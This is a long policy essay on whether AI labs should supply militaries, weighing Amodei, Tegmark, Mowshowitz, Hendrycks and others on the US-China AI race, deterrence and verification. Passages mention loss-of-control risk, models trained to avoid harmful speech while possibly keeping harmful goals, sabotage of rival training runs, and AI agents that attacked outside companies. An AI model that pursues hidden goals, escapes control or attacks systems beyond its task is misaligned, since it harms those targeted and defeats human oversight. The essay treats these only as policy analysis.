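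In the last two steps of Amodei's argument, supplying the military becomes part of the safety mission. He writes that democracies should use AI to resist autocracies, and that Anthropic therefore considers it important to provide AI to the intelligence and defense agencies of the United States and its democratic allies. This connects safety to defense work better than Aschenbrenner's argument did, because a defense contract gives the technology to the people who defend the country, even if it does little to maintain the lead in AI.

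The first three steps concern AI that did not exist when Amodei wrote, but Anthropic was selling the government the Claude models available at the time. Someone who accepts the argument could reply that armies take years to learn to use a new technology and should start early. Amodei also gives reasons that apply now, such as helping Ukraine against Russia and Taiwan against cyberattacks. He also wants democracies to use their intelligence services to "disrupt and degrade" autocracies from the inside, which many people would not call defense.

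Amodei's argument is weaker as a reason for Anthropic itself to do defense work. Even if democracies need AI for their defense, OpenAI, Google and xAI all have Pentagon contracts and could supply it. Amodei argues that if one company does not build powerful AI, others will do so nearly as fast. By the same reasoning, the Pentagon would lose little if Anthropic stayed out, unless Claude were clearly better for some purpose. The case for Anthropic taking part then depends largely on it being a more careful supplier, which is the argument for influence from inside.

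Amodei accepts that taking time to build AI carefully is in "genuine tension" with the need to stay ahead of authoritarian countries. The runaway advantage makes this tension worse, because a lead matters most when AI begins to improve itself, which is also when a mistake in training might be hardest to correct. In January 2026 he proposed denying China chips for a few years and using the time gained to build more carefully, which is close to Aschenbrenner's idea of spending a lead.

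### What the rule forbids and what it leaves to judgment

Amodei ranks democracies second among the actors he fears, so he wants to arm them only within limits. He compares them to an immune system, which protects the body but can also attack it. His rule is that democracies should defend themselves with AI "in all ways except those which would make us more like our autocratic adversaries". He then considers each of the four tools and reaches different conclusions about them.

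| Tool | What he fears | Position in January 2026 | Added in June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domestic mass surveillance | A government reads everyone's communications and stamps out dissent before it spreads | Forbidden | End the bulk purchase and analysis of Americans' data for surveillance |
| Mass propaganda | AI agents that know people for years shape all their opinions | Forbidden | No specific proposal |
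| Fully autonomous weapons | A handful of people control an army that never refuses orders | Allowed, with great caution and safeguards | Ban their use inside the country; make them answer to courts and senior officers |
| Strategic decision-making | An AI adviser helps a leader seize power | Allowed, with great caution and safeguards | No specific proposal |

Amodei calls the first two "bright red lines". He finds the other two harder to judge because democracies could legitimately use them for defense. His main fear about autonomous weapons is that too few "fingers on the button" would let one person or a small group run a drone army without anyone else's cooperation. More people would need to be able to refuse, and he suggests that courts or legislatures might need a direct role in oversight.

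The rule is worded less precisely than the table. Democracies and autocracies both spy on foreign governments, break into foreign computers and try to kill enemy soldiers, so a ban on everything autocracies do would leave almost no defense work. Amodei seems to mean resemblance in how a government treats its own citizens. That reading would explain the ban on domestic surveillance and permit a great deal of foreign surveillance. It is less clear whether he would forbid AI propaganda aimed at people in other countries, since in 2024 he wanted democracies to win the "information war".

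He also intends the rule to be stricter than existing law. His example is a government recording every conversation in public places. This would probably be constitutional in the United States, and until recently nobody could have listened to so many recordings. AI could transcribe them all and work out the loyalties of most citizens. A company that followed Amodei's rule would have to refuse to help even if government lawyers approved the project, so it could not accept an all-lawful-use clause without further limits.

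Mowshowitz, in *On The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), agreed that clear lines are hard to draw here, but added that a line only works if it is painful to keep. By that standard, Amodei's limit on autonomous weapons was soft, since he left it to judgment. Anthropic took a firmer position the next month in its dispute with the Pentagon.

### Military power and regulation in the June 2026 essay

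By June, Amodei thought the evidence for his view of AI had become much stronger. He pointed to Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model whose hacking abilities had alarmed governments and banks. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he wrote that AI was likely to become the main source of any nation's military and economic power. He thought a virtual country of 100 million geniuses could assign 10 million each to military strategy, building drones, weapons research and intelligence, and that a country even three years behind might be like medieval swordsmen facing Marines from the Second World War.

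Three years is much longer than the 6 to 12 months that he later gave as the usual American lead over China. If China stays that close, neither country would have the kind of advantage the Marines have in his comparison. The comparison could still apply if the leader's advantage grew quickly, as he fears it might, or if export controls held China back. In January he had described China as several years behind in making advanced chips in large numbers, and the number of geniuses each country could run would depend on its supply of chips.

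Amodei later described the coalition he had proposed in 2024 in more detail and on somewhat different terms. Its members would share chips among themselves and deny them to adversaries. They would also use AI to defend one another, pooling intelligence and ensuring they had enough cyber defenses, drones and computing capacity for classified work. The proposal resembles a military alliance built around AI, which goes well beyond selling software to the Pentagon.

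Amodei now required members of the alliance to reject AI-powered repression, so the limits on democracies became part of its terms. Each country would keep full authority over its own affairs, and countries less naturally aligned with democracies could join if they met the alliance's standards. He hoped that the whole world would eventually join. Some governments might find these terms easier to accept than a demand to support the promotion of democracy. The terms would still be hard for China to accept because it would have to give up much of its surveillance system.

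Amodei's position changed more on domestic regulation. Anthropic had mostly asked for transparency laws, which require developers to disclose their safety procedures and tests, but he now wanted binding rules like those for aircraft. Independent testers would examine the most powerful models for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could block a model that failed. Amodei also asked for protections against political favoritism in the use of this power, presumably because a government might otherwise punish a company it disliked.

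Regulation of this kind partly addresses the worry that racing makes developers reckless, at least among companies inside the coalition. If all of them have to pass the same tests, none gains much by skipping them. The rules would not directly affect developers outside the coalition, and the extra testing would use up some of the lead.

Amodei had also become more direct about weapons. He saw a legitimate case for using fully autonomous weapons against foreign enemies, citing Russia's invasion of Ukraine, but no justification for using them against Americans. He proposed that a legal review panel or the courts might control an "off switch", or that developers could train the systems to respond to legitimate oversight. Nobody has shown that such training would work in a war, when an enemy would have a strong incentive to fake a court order.

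### Tegmark's argument that nobody wins the race

Max Tegmark, who heads the Future of Life Institute and announced the weapons pledge in 2018, attacked the entente the same month Amodei proposed it. He argued in *The Hopium Wars* that the plan fails even for someone who cares only about American security. In his view, Amodei's proposal to "scale quickly" means racing toward AGI. If the West races, he reasoned, China will almost certainly race too, and both will cut corners on safety.

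Tegmark calls the race to build AGI a "suicide race" because both sides lose if either finishes. He argues that developers are closer to building AGI than to knowing how to control it, so the first country to build it would lose control of it, whatever kind of government it had.

His reasons for expecting this are partly technical. He wrote that most work on making language models safe trains them not to say harmful things but does not ensure that they lack harmful goals. Researchers could not yet measure or even properly define a model's goals. He also expected AGI to combine language models with memory, tools and other software, and thought research on controlling such systems had barely begun. He challenged anyone who disagreed to publish a plan for controlling such a system.

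Tegmark's alternative is "tool AI", controllable AI that helps people accomplish specific goals. He thinks it can deliver almost everything people currently want from AI, including new medicines, safer roads and cheaper goods. Each country would allow any tool that met its safety standards, as it does with drugs and aircraft. Before building AGI, a company would have to give numerical evidence that the system was safe. For comparison, he cites a limit of 0.0001% a year on the risk of a reactor meltdown. He thinks waiting another couple of decades for AGI would be worth it, if necessary.

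Tegmark's critique is mainly about what a frontier lab builds and less about who buys it, so his proposal leaves room for some defense work. He counts today's military AI as tool AI, since commanders don't want to lose control of their weapons. The 2018 pledge would still rule out killing without a human decision. But a company could help the Pentagon with intelligence or cyber defense and stay within his strategy, as long as it was not also racing to build AGI.

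The line between tools and AGI has become harder to draw. Companies sell general models that can run for days on their own as tools for office work. OpenAI's swarm of agents attacked outside companies in the summer of 2026, which suggests that some systems already in use don't meet Tegmark's definition of a tool, because their developers could not fully control them.

Amodei would also dispute how much people could gain from tools alone. In the 2024 essay, he described AI that would perform and direct nearly all of a biologist's work, rather than just analyze data. He expected this to compress 50 to 100 years of medical progress into 5 to 10. On his view, many people would die because Tegmark's approach would take decades longer, while Tegmark holds that saving them doesn't justify risking everyone else's lives.

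### How much depends on control

A commenter under *The Hopium Wars* suggested that the key question is whether losing control of AI is more likely and more dangerous than permanent authoritarian rule. The commenter put Amodei's estimate of the chance of catastrophe from AI at 5% to 25%, and guessed, without evidence from Amodei, that he would put the chance of permanent authoritarianism at 50% to 75% if nobody acted to prevent it. Someone with those beliefs would naturally worry more about who wins the AI race than about losing control of AI.

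An example with invented numbers illustrates the disagreement. A future in which democracies win and keep control of the AI has a value of 1, and any future in which people lose control has a value of 0. The value of a future in which an autocracy wins and keeps control is somewhere in between. Suppose democracies have a 90% chance of winning if they race and a 50% chance if they hold back while China carries on.

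| Chance that the winner keeps control, if democracies race | Same, if they hold back | Value of an autocratic victory | Value of racing | Value of holding back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 90% | 0.1 | 0.73 | 0.50 |
| 80% | 90% | 0.8 | 0.78 | 0.81 |
| 5% | 30% | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.17 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.03 |

The top row roughly matches Amodei's position, that control is likely either way and an autocratic victory would be terrible, so racing is better. If an autocratic victory were only somewhat worse than a democratic one, holding back would be slightly better. Tegmark's position resembles the third row. The last row shows that low odds of control don't support his conclusion unless waiting would improve them. Otherwise, democracies might as well try to win. He expects waiting to help, because companies that could not sell AGI until they could control it would have a strong reason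 to learn how.

Amodei takes the danger seriously but doesn't think disaster is the likely result. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, which doesn't answer Tegmark by name, he writes that many predictions of disaster rest on a vague argument about incentives, in which a model trained on many tasks learns that power helps with all of them and therefore seizes it. In his experience, models pick up a range of humanlike characters from the text they learn from, rather than pursuing a single narrow goal. He still thinks there is a real chance that dangerous behavior could emerge in other ways.

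Mowshowitz thought this misdescribed the pessimists. He quoted a reply from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the field, that a superintelligence with a hundred goals has as much use for power as one with a single goal. This fairly answers the point about narrow goals, but it doesn't settle how likely current training methods are to produce a model that would take power from people, which neither side can yet measure.

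### Whether anyone could agree to stop

Tegmark's strategy requires that China also refrain from building AGI. He expects each government to restrict unsafe AI out of self-interest, as governments already do with drugs and aircraft, without waiting for a treaty. The United States and China could then harmonize their rules and together press other countries to follow. Governments don't usually see aircraft safety standards as concessions to a rival, and he hopes they would see AI standards the same way.

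Amodei regards stopping, or even substantially slowing, the technology as "fundamentally untenable". He argues that the recipe for powerful AI is simple, so if one company didn't build it, others would do so almost as soon. If every company in the democracies stopped, authoritarian countries would keep going, and he sees no way to persuade them to stop, because the technology is so valuable and nobody can enforce an agreement. He says he is generally skeptical of international cooperation on AI, but he makes a partial exception for biological weapons because dictators don't want bioterrorism either.

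The exception weakens his case somewhat. A dictator who fears a plague has just as much reason to fear an AI that nobody can control, since it would end the dictator's power too. Amodei could reply that governments agree about what a plague does, while many doubt that AI would escape control. He could add that powerful AI offers a country far more than germ weapons do, so the temptation to cheat is greater. But then his pessimism depends partly on the Chinese government's beliefs about the danger, and those might change.

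Amodei also wants a worldwide taboo on AI-enabled totalitarianism, and would treat some large-scale AI surveillance as a crime against humanity. The international cooperation this requires looks at least as difficult to achieve as a ban on uncontrollable AI, because China would have to give up something it already does rather than forgo something that does not yet exist.

Amodei has since moved partway toward his critics. By September 2026, in "We Must Pace the Frontier", he wanted companies in democracies to coordinate on slowing down. Mowshowitz wants much more. In an interview for The Cognitive Revolution's *Pick Your Poison*, he argued that even if developers did everything basically right, the odds of a bad outcome would remain large unless countries cooperated to a degree he called "reasonably unprecedented".

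### Objections to the adversarial framing

Like Amodei, Mowshowitz opposes selling chips to China, but he objects to presenting the situation in what he calls an aggressively adversarial way, which he thinks makes good outcomes less likely. Amodei finds it especially alarming that one country might use AI to gain power over others. Mowshowitz answers that countries have used most technologies in history this way, and that the country most likely to impose its will with AI is presumably the United States.

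He also finds it curious that Amodei ranks AI companies below autocracies that don't build frontier models at all. Amodei argues that companies lack the legitimacy and infrastructure of a state, so much of what they would need to do to seize power would be illegal or look very suspicious. That seems right for now, but it would be less reassuring if companies ran large parts of a government's military and intelligence work, as they might after years of the contracts Amodei defends. In June Amodei went further, writing that AI might soon be too capable to entrust fully to either governments or companies.

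Mowshowitz's deeper objection is that democracies may not stay democratic even if they win. He thinks democracy has succeeded partly because governments needed large numbers of willing people to work, fight and come up with ideas. Powerful AI would remove that need everywhere, including in the United States. If he is right, a military victory over the autocracies would not remove one of the main causes of Amodei's fear.

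He also criticized the end of the January essay, where he thought Amodei affirmed a commitment to racing without discussing how to build the capacity to slow down later. He quoted another critic, Harlan Stewart, who noticed that Anthropic had reversed the burden of proof. In 2023 the company said it should assume AI might be extremely hard to make safe unless it had sufficient evidence otherwise. Amodei now wrote that much stronger action would require stronger evidence of imminent, concrete danger. Anthropic's November 2026 training delay partly addresses the complaint, since by Amodei's account no incident prompted it.

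On November 18, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that works on catastrophic risks from AI, released a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The signers accused Anthropic of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first, The Next Web (2026) reported in *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO*. The organizers also cited the company's decision in February to drop its commitments to pause unilaterally. Their newsletter, *AISN #86*, reported more than 1,000 signatures by November 24.

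Tegmark signed the statement, as did the psychologist Steven Pinker and the computer scientist Judea Pearl. In a separate post, Tegmark described a growing split in the AI safety community, with one camp thinking that superintelligence is inevitable and that it is therefore better if their own group builds it. The signers also included accelerationists, who want AI to advance faster, so the statement is poor evidence of how many people share Tegmark's reasons. The charge concerned racing and broken commitments more than military contracts. A signer could think that Anthropic should stop building toward superintelligence and still not object to the company helping Ukraine defend its computer networks.

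## The claim that China is racing, and the strategies offered instead

Aschenbrenner and Amodei both assume that China will pursue powerful AI hard enough to put democracies that slow down at a disadvantage. In *How China Thinks About AI*, Thompson (2026) writes that people often give him this as the reason America can't slow down. He adds that many people in the AI industry who defend American strategy to him begin by saying they aren't China experts.

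Race framing runs together three claims:

- Chinese companies compete with American ones for customers and prestige.
- The Chinese state wants AI for its military.
- The Chinese state is racing to build superintelligence.

Chinese military use of AI is a reason to help American forces keep up with current technology, but commercial competition does not justify supplying the Pentagon. Aschenbrenner's view that a lead of a few months could be decisive depends much more on the claim about superintelligence, which has the weakest evidence.

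### What companies, the military and the state are doing

Chinese companies clearly compete hard. Zhou Li's (周力, 2026) essay on AI development and governance, *从技术变革到全球治理，人工智能的发展态势与秩序构建*, describes an escalating "model race" and a shrinking gap with the United States. Zhou points to Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July 2026, which placed fourth among 189 models in one independent ranking. Race language is therefore not only American, but the contest Zhou describes is between cheap open models and expensive closed ones, and over which countries have enough electricity.

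Some of these companies also want to build AGI. Thompson cites a leaked transcript from May 2026 in which DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors that this was his goal. Martin Chorzempa, an economist who studies China, told Thompson that Chinese labs take AGI and self-improving AI more seriously than most specialists believe. He thinks they see themselves as fast followers who can leave the hard problems of alignment and security to the Americans. In the LessWrong post *Trump on superintelligence*, jacquesthibs (2026) suggests that Chinese companies have started to believe in AGI but not in superintelligence.

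Chinese companies have much less money to spend on AI than American ones. Chan (2026), a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, told a House committee in April that Alibaba planned to invest a little over $53 billion in AI over three years. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend $650 billion in 2026 alone. That averages about nine times as much per company per year as Alibaba planned.

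Chan said that China's military and security agencies have long sought to use AI for defense and attack. He doubts that Beijing is racing to AGI, so he has no obvious reason to exaggerate these efforts. It is harder to tell from public sources how much progress the agencies have made. China has accepted some limits, at least in words. In November 2024, Xi Jinping and Joe Biden agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. After Xi met Donald Trump in November 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two had agreed that humans should stay involved in military decisions, though the Chinese record of the meeting gives little detail.

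The main official plans say very little about superintelligence.

| Date | Plan | Relevant aims |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | New Generation AI Development Plan | Lead the world in AI by 2030, with an AI industry worth 1 trillion yuan |
| 2025 | AI+ Initiative | Spread AI through industry, science and public services; no mention of AGI |
| March 2026 | 15th Five-Year Plan | "Explore development paths" for general AI; take "extraordinary measures" to overcome export controls, especially on chips |

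VandeHei (2026) reports in *Inside China's mind on AI* that Chinese officials concentrate on domestic uses of AI that they can monitor and steer. A government racing to superintelligence with a limited supply of chips would probably have to pool them, but Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* finds no concerted move by China to do that.

Chan compares China's effort to make nearly its whole semiconductor supply chain domestic to the Manhattan Project. Chinese chips made up 41% of the country's AI chip market in 2025, whereas the American company Nvidia had at least 90% before 2023. Chinese manufacturers hope to increase their output of advanced chips fivefold within one or two years, although export controls still keep them from getting the best equipment. The same chips could power factory robots or a superintelligence project, so the effort is better evidence of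 China's future capabilities than of its intentions.

Specialists had become less certain about China's aims by late 2026. In November, an article in *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, warned that AI could develop its own goals during an intelligence explosion and threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, called this the strongest such language he had seen in an outlet that authoritative. The article did not call for slowing down, and it may not represent government policy. A government that believes in an intelligence explosion has reason both to fear it and to try to reach it first.

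### The case that the race is an American story

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI governance at Cambridge, made a prominent case against the claim that China is racing in "The Most Dangerous Fiction" (2025), concluding that the idea of a Chinese race to superintelligence and lasting dominance is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) quote this with approval in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* and add that the secrecy and technology controls of the nuclear arms race are not yet visible in AI. That could change, since Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* mentions public reports that Beijing was considering limits on exports of its most advanced models, though Chinese lab leaders said they had felt no pressure to close them.

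In The Wire China in 2025, Ó hÉigeartaigh and the researcher Kristy Loke argued that most of China's influential policy advisers doubted that AGI was close. They wrote that the real race to AGI was among American companies, which used the prospect of Chinese AGI to justify their race.

In *China Hawks are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race*, published in Obsolete in November 2024, the journalist Garrison Lovely examined one prominent source of the claim that China is racing. A congressional commission on China had just recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to build AGI, and one of its members told Reuters that China was racing toward AGI. Lovely found only a handful of mentions of AGI in the commission's 793-page report, all in the sections recommending that the United States race to build it. He compared this to the "missile gap" of the late 1950s, when American politicians warned that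 the Soviet Union was ahead in long-range missiles. The Soviet Union turned out to have four, while the United States had dozens. Lovely acknowledged that he had not shown that China was not racing.

Many of the people who say China is racing benefit from the claim. Transformer recounts that Sam Altman told US intelligence officials in 2017 that China had launched an AGI Manhattan Project and that OpenAI needed billions in government money to keep up. One official later concluded that this was just a sales pitch.

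The safety community also helped spread the idea. Open Philanthropy, a foundation concerned with catastrophic risks, funded RAND and a Georgetown University center whose alumni worked on the Biden administration's chip controls. Many officials in that administration came to believe that the first country to build AGI would gain lasting dominance. The foundation, now called Coefficient Giving, is Transformer's main funder, so it has also supported critics of the race framing.

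### Why China's present aims may not settle the matter

Someone could accept all of this and still worry about China, because governments can change their plans much faster than they can build factories and power stations. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* quotes Aschenbrenner, who wrote that the picture could look very different "if and when" the Chinese Communist Party mobilized for a race to AGI. China already has good engineers, plentiful electricity and a huge chip program. On this view, American planners should prepare for what China could do, as military planners usually do with a rival.

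This is a good reply, but it supports preparation better than racing. A Chinese crash program would start from behind. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* puts American computing power at about ten times China's, and Chan expects individual Chinese chips to lag the best American ones for the foreseeable future. Pooling enough chips to catch up would be hard to hide, so the United States would probably have some warning, though it might have much less if China could steal a finished model.

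A comment by the pseudonymous writer Gwern, which Lovely reprinted, suggests that an American success would prompt China to race. Gwern relied on the physicist Steve Hsu, who had returned from meetings in China convinced that people there were content to let the Americans go first and then copy what worked. If the United States built AGI a year ahead, Gwern argued, Xi would declare an emergency and start a real race. The United States would then have a year to attack China's program, buy China off, or watch the lead disappear. Gwern thought that people who wanted to race had no answer to the question "Then what?"

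Gwern went too far in writing that there was no race at all. *Gwern on creating your own AI race and China's fast follower* quotes Hsu describing national plans for data centers, chips and electricity to help China keep up in AI. Keeping up is less ambitious than coming first, but it requires much of the same equipment.

### How race framing can make itself true

Chip controls are the best evidence that American policy can change Chinese behavior. Chan writes that the controls of 2022 and 2023 shocked the Chinese government and pushed it to make chip self-sufficiency its priority. He thinks they slowed Chinese AI in the short run but may speed up Chinese chipmaking in the long run.

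Race language can also weaken the position of people in China who want more caution. The policy researcher Samm Sacks was at a conference in Shanghai in July 2025 when the White House published its AI Action Plan, which opens by declaring a race for global dominance. A Chinese participant said this made it very hard for people there to argue for safety guardrails. Werner (2024) argues in *The AI Arms Race Isn't Inevitable* that American labs' zero-sum messages win government support at home but give China a reason to join the race.

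An example with invented numbers shows why the reaction matters. Suppose the chance of a catastrophe, from an American point of view, depends on which countries start a crash program to build superintelligence.

| | China does not race | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **United States does not race** | 5% | 70% |
| **United States races** | 10% | 40% |

If China has a 20% chance of racing whatever the United States does, the risk is 16% if the United States races and 18% if it doesn't, so racing is slightly safer. But if an American program raises the chance of a Chinese one to 80%, the risk from racing is 34%, while the risk from holding back is still 18%. With these numbers, racing is the worse choice whenever it would raise the chance of a Chinese program above about 27%. A supporter of racing therefore has to argue that China will probably race anyway, or that an American program would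 do little to provoke it.

Defense work might contribute to such a reaction. Zhou cites foreign reports that the US military used generative AI to select targets in operations against Iran. Beijing can treat these reports as evidence of what American companies are building AI for, just as Americans do with reports about Chinese companies.

### The use of China against regulation

In *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), Gilad Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for a common form of race framing, the belief that a country must give up safety oversight to win the AI race and protect itself. He accepts that AI creates real security problems, but asks whether deregulation would solve them. The case for deregulation holds only if a lead gained this way would last, safety rules would slow companies considerably, and the extra speed would bring more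 security than the rules would.

Abiri disputes all of these. He notes that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems fell from 9% to 2% in 13 months. He argues that clear rules can help companies by reducing uncertainty, although much of the research on this concerns environmental regulation. He also expects that weaker oversight would help hostile groups use American AI for propaganda, hacking and biological weapons.

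His point about short leads is a problem for his own position. If dangerous abilities reach other countries' models within months, American rules can't stop someone from getting them by downloading a foreign model. This is a reason to want international rules as well as national ones, but it doesn't show that removing national rules would help.

Companies used the argument openly when the White House asked for comments on its AI plan in March 2025. OpenAI warned of a Chinese Communist Party "determined to overtake us by 2030", and Google wrote that policy decisions would determine the outcome of a global competition. OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in its submission, by Transformer's count, and invoked it in every policy proposal, including those for faster data center construction, looser copyright rules for training data and more government use of AI. OpenAI was a potential supplier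 to the government, so this last proposal was also a request for business.

Others have cited competition with China to oppose safety laws directly. In 2024 California considered SB 1047, a bill that would have required developers to test powerful models for safety before release. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website warning that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". The next year, the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state AI regulation, which its supporters defended in similar terms. The ban never became law.

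People who believe in the contest with China can still support AI regulation. In a June 2026 essay, Amodei proposed both binding safety rules and a military alliance built around AI. The American advantage in computing power also leaves room for rules. If safety testing used 2% of that power, a tenfold advantage would become a 9.8-fold one. But a lab that describes its defense work as part of a race strengthens the argument against regulation, even if it wants regulation itself, because its competitors can use the same words to oppose the rules.

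### The danger of war

Rendall and colleagues argue that the United States faces three risks in a race to superintelligence. It could lose, provoke a war, or win and then lose control of its own AI. The risk of war is the most directly relevant to defense work, because that risk comes partly from armies using AI far less capable than superintelligence.

Military AI shortens the time leaders have to think in a crisis. A government that fears losing its nuclear weapons in a sudden attack might let software decide when to launch them, and the Soviet "dead hand" system is a partial precedent. AI is also much harder to count than missiles, and tests of its abilities are imprecise, so two governments could both expect to win the same war. One might even enter it without knowing the other had already broken into its computers.

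Rendall and colleagues acknowledge that AI could also reduce miscalculation and help monitor arms control agreements, so their argument does not rule out all defense work. It gives a lab strong reasons to refuse work on nuclear command and to be wary of systems that speed up decisions in a crisis, but much less reason to refuse translation or equipment maintenance. These reasons apply even if China is not racing to superintelligence.

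### Deterrence by sabotage

In "Superintelligence Strategy" (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that nobody should race to build superintelligence, because it could be a decisive weapon. Hendrycks runs the Center for AI Safety. Wang, who ran the Pentagon contractor Scale AI at the time, had told Trump less than two months earlier, in a full-page newspaper advertisement, that America had to win the "AI War".

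Their reasoning goes roughly as follows:

1. A country that alone controlled superintelligence could overpower all others, and one that lost control of it could endanger everybody.
2. Its rivals would therefore want to stop it before it succeeded.
3. They could do so by spying on the project, secretly corrupting its training, openly attacking its computers or, as a last resort, bombing its data centers.
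4. Each country knows this, so none has much to gain from trying.

Hendrycks and his coauthors call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, the idea that two nuclear powers will not attack each other because both would be destroyed. They want to use the threat of attack to prevent a race, whereas Katzke and Futerman had treated it as a reason to stay out of one. To make deterrence more stable, Hendrycks and his coauthors want governments to tell one another which projects would provoke sabotage, and to build data centers away from cities. Their strategy also includes keeping dangerous AI from terrorists and strengthening American production of chips and drones.

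Rendall and colleagues doubt that the threat would be credible. Cyberattacks might not stop a well-defended project, and it is hard to imagine China or the United States bombing a nuclear power over computer research that looks harmless. Leaders who think of superintelligence as science fiction would be even less likely to take the risk. But leaders might take it if they could see an intelligence explosion under way, just as the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba.

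Deterrence also requires governments to recognize a bid for dominance. A missile launch is obvious, but a data center training a superintelligence may look much like one serving office workers. Leading labs already use AI to speed up their own research. Either that counts as a bid and several are under way, or rivals would have to agree on which later step counts. A mistake could start a war or let a real bid succeed.

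This strategy gives a lab some reasons to do defense work. The United States would need to monitor foreign projects, protect its own systems and be able to sabotage others, and AI with strong hacking skills would help with all of this. But the strategy also makes any lab close to superintelligence a target, particularly if it works in secret with the military. A company that supplied the Pentagon with cyber weapons would be helping to deter other countries from racing to automate AI research, even if it was racing to do so itself.

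### Agreements that inspectors can check

Other people with security backgrounds want to negotiate. In *Ahead of Beijing*, Kelly, Beall and Elmgren call for the United States and China to work together on the risk of losing control of AI. Steven Kelly is a retired FBI agent who served on the National Security Council staff, and Mark Beall was the first director of AI strategy and policy at the Pentagon's AI center.

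Verification would probably start with chips. Training the most capable models takes huge numbers of specialized chips, which few factories can make, and the data centers that hold them use a lot of electricity. Governments could declare where their chips are and let inspectors count them. Checking what the chips are doing is harder, because inspectors would need records of the computing work, or devices that monitor it, that don't reveal a company's secrets.

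Rendall and colleagues are unsure whether governments would accept that much monitoring. Even if they did, better algorithms would probably let people build superintelligence on widely available hardware in the long run. In that case, a limit on chips would only delay the problem.

They are more hopeful about cooperation on safety research. No country benefits when a rival loses control of a superintelligence, so each has a reason to share methods that prevent it. During the Cold War the United States gave the Soviet Union information about permissive action links, devices that block unauthorized use of nuclear weapons. Chorzempa's remark that Chinese labs hope to rely on American alignment work suggests they would use such help, though it might also let them develop more powerful AI sooner.

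The U.S. and Chinese governments had begun to talk about AI by the end of 2026. Tsinghua CISS's *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (2026) records that Trump and Xi agreed in May to start an official dialogue on AI. After their November meeting, Trump said they would do "some joint guardrails". Neither government has announced inspections or limits on training.

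The two governments also worry about different things. According to Catherine Thorbecke's *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (The Straits Times, 2026), Beijing is more concerned that people will use AI to tear society apart than that AI will escape control. Thorbecke wants the two governments to begin with threats that both recognize.

An agreement limiting the training of more powerful models would still allow defense work with existing ones. Labs could even help intelligence agencies detect cheating. Secrecy would make inspections difficult, because a military that ran classified work in a data center would not want foreign inspectors inside it. A lab that hoped for such an agreement would have good reason to keep its military systems physically separate from the computers it uses to train new models.

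## Describing the work as intelligence, cyber defense and logistics

A company can defend military contracts by pointing out that much of what armed forces and intelligence agencies do involves no fighting. Their staff translate documents, order spare parts, guard computer networks and try to learn what other governments are planning. According to this argument, a lab that helps with these tasks makes its country safer without building weapons or deciding whom to kill. The argument doesn't depend on the claim that China is racing to build superintelligence.

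Many military uses of AI clearly do fit this description. In December 2025 the Pentagon opened GenAI.mil, which gives its staff access to commercial models. More than 1.3 million people used it in the first five months, according to DefenseScoop's *DOD expands classified AI work with 8 companies, excluding Anthropic* (2026). The platform does not handle classified information, so presumably most of this was office work. Emelia Probasco, a researcher at Georgetown University, spoke of "boring applications" like these in Scientific American's *How Anthropic’s safety-first ethos collided with the Pentagon*. But the number of users is a poor guide to the stakes, because one model that helps choose bombing targets could matter more than a million people using AI to draft memos.

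### What Anthropic allowed in 2024

Anthropic wrote a version of this distinction into its government contracts in June 2024. Its *Expanding access to Claude for government* announced exceptions to the company's general usage policy that let a few carefully selected agencies use Claude for legally authorized foreign intelligence analysis. Its examples were fighting human trafficking, exposing covert influence or sabotage campaigns, and warning of possible military action early enough for diplomats to prevent it.

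Anthropic kept its bans on disinformation campaigns, censorship, malicious cyber operations, and the design or use of weapons. A shorter support page also listed domestic surveillance as a banned use. The exceptions covered only models at AI Safety Level 2, the level Anthropic then gave to models it did not think posed catastrophic risks.

An agency could therefore use Claude to find out what a foreign army was doing, but not to help design a missile. The terms were much less clear about what the agency could do with the information.

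Five months later Anthropic began offering Claude through Palantir. The companies said it would help agencies quickly process large amounts of complex data and find patterns in it, according to Axios' *Anthropic, Palantir, Amazon team up on defense AI* (2024). Futurism quoted their claim that it would also help officials decide "in time-sensitive situations", which could describe an evacuation or an airstrike. It also noted that Palantir had won a $480 million Army contract that year for the Maven Smart System, which identifies targets.

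### The argument on LessWrong

The partnership troubled some people in the AI safety community, who argued about it with unusual openness. Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic whose team looks for mistakes in the company's approach to safety, defended the partnership in November 2024 in *evhub's Shortform*, his thread on LessWrong. He said that he had shown the post to Anthropic first and that the views were his own.

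Hubinger argued that people who take catastrophic risks seriously need to engage with the US government, because it is an extremely important actor and nobody can realistically keep it from using AI. He thought some military uses would need very careful thought, but intelligence analysis seemed "definitely fine" to him. He also feared that people who tried to prevent every possible government misuse of AI would lose their focus on catastrophic risks. He called this "Everything-Bagel AI Safety", after an essay by the journalist Ezra Klein about liberals who load every project with extra goals.

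His first point is a better argument for talking to governments than for selling to intelligence agencies. Anthropic had already engaged with the British government by letting its AI safety institute test a model before release. He might reply that a supplier learns more about its customer and has more influence over it.

A commenter who often criticized Anthropic mostly agreed with him. The commenter thought the risks from AI hardly depend on its use in military technology or intelligence analysis. They worried more that defense work would distort Anthropic's thinking and make it harder for the government and the public to hold the company accountable.

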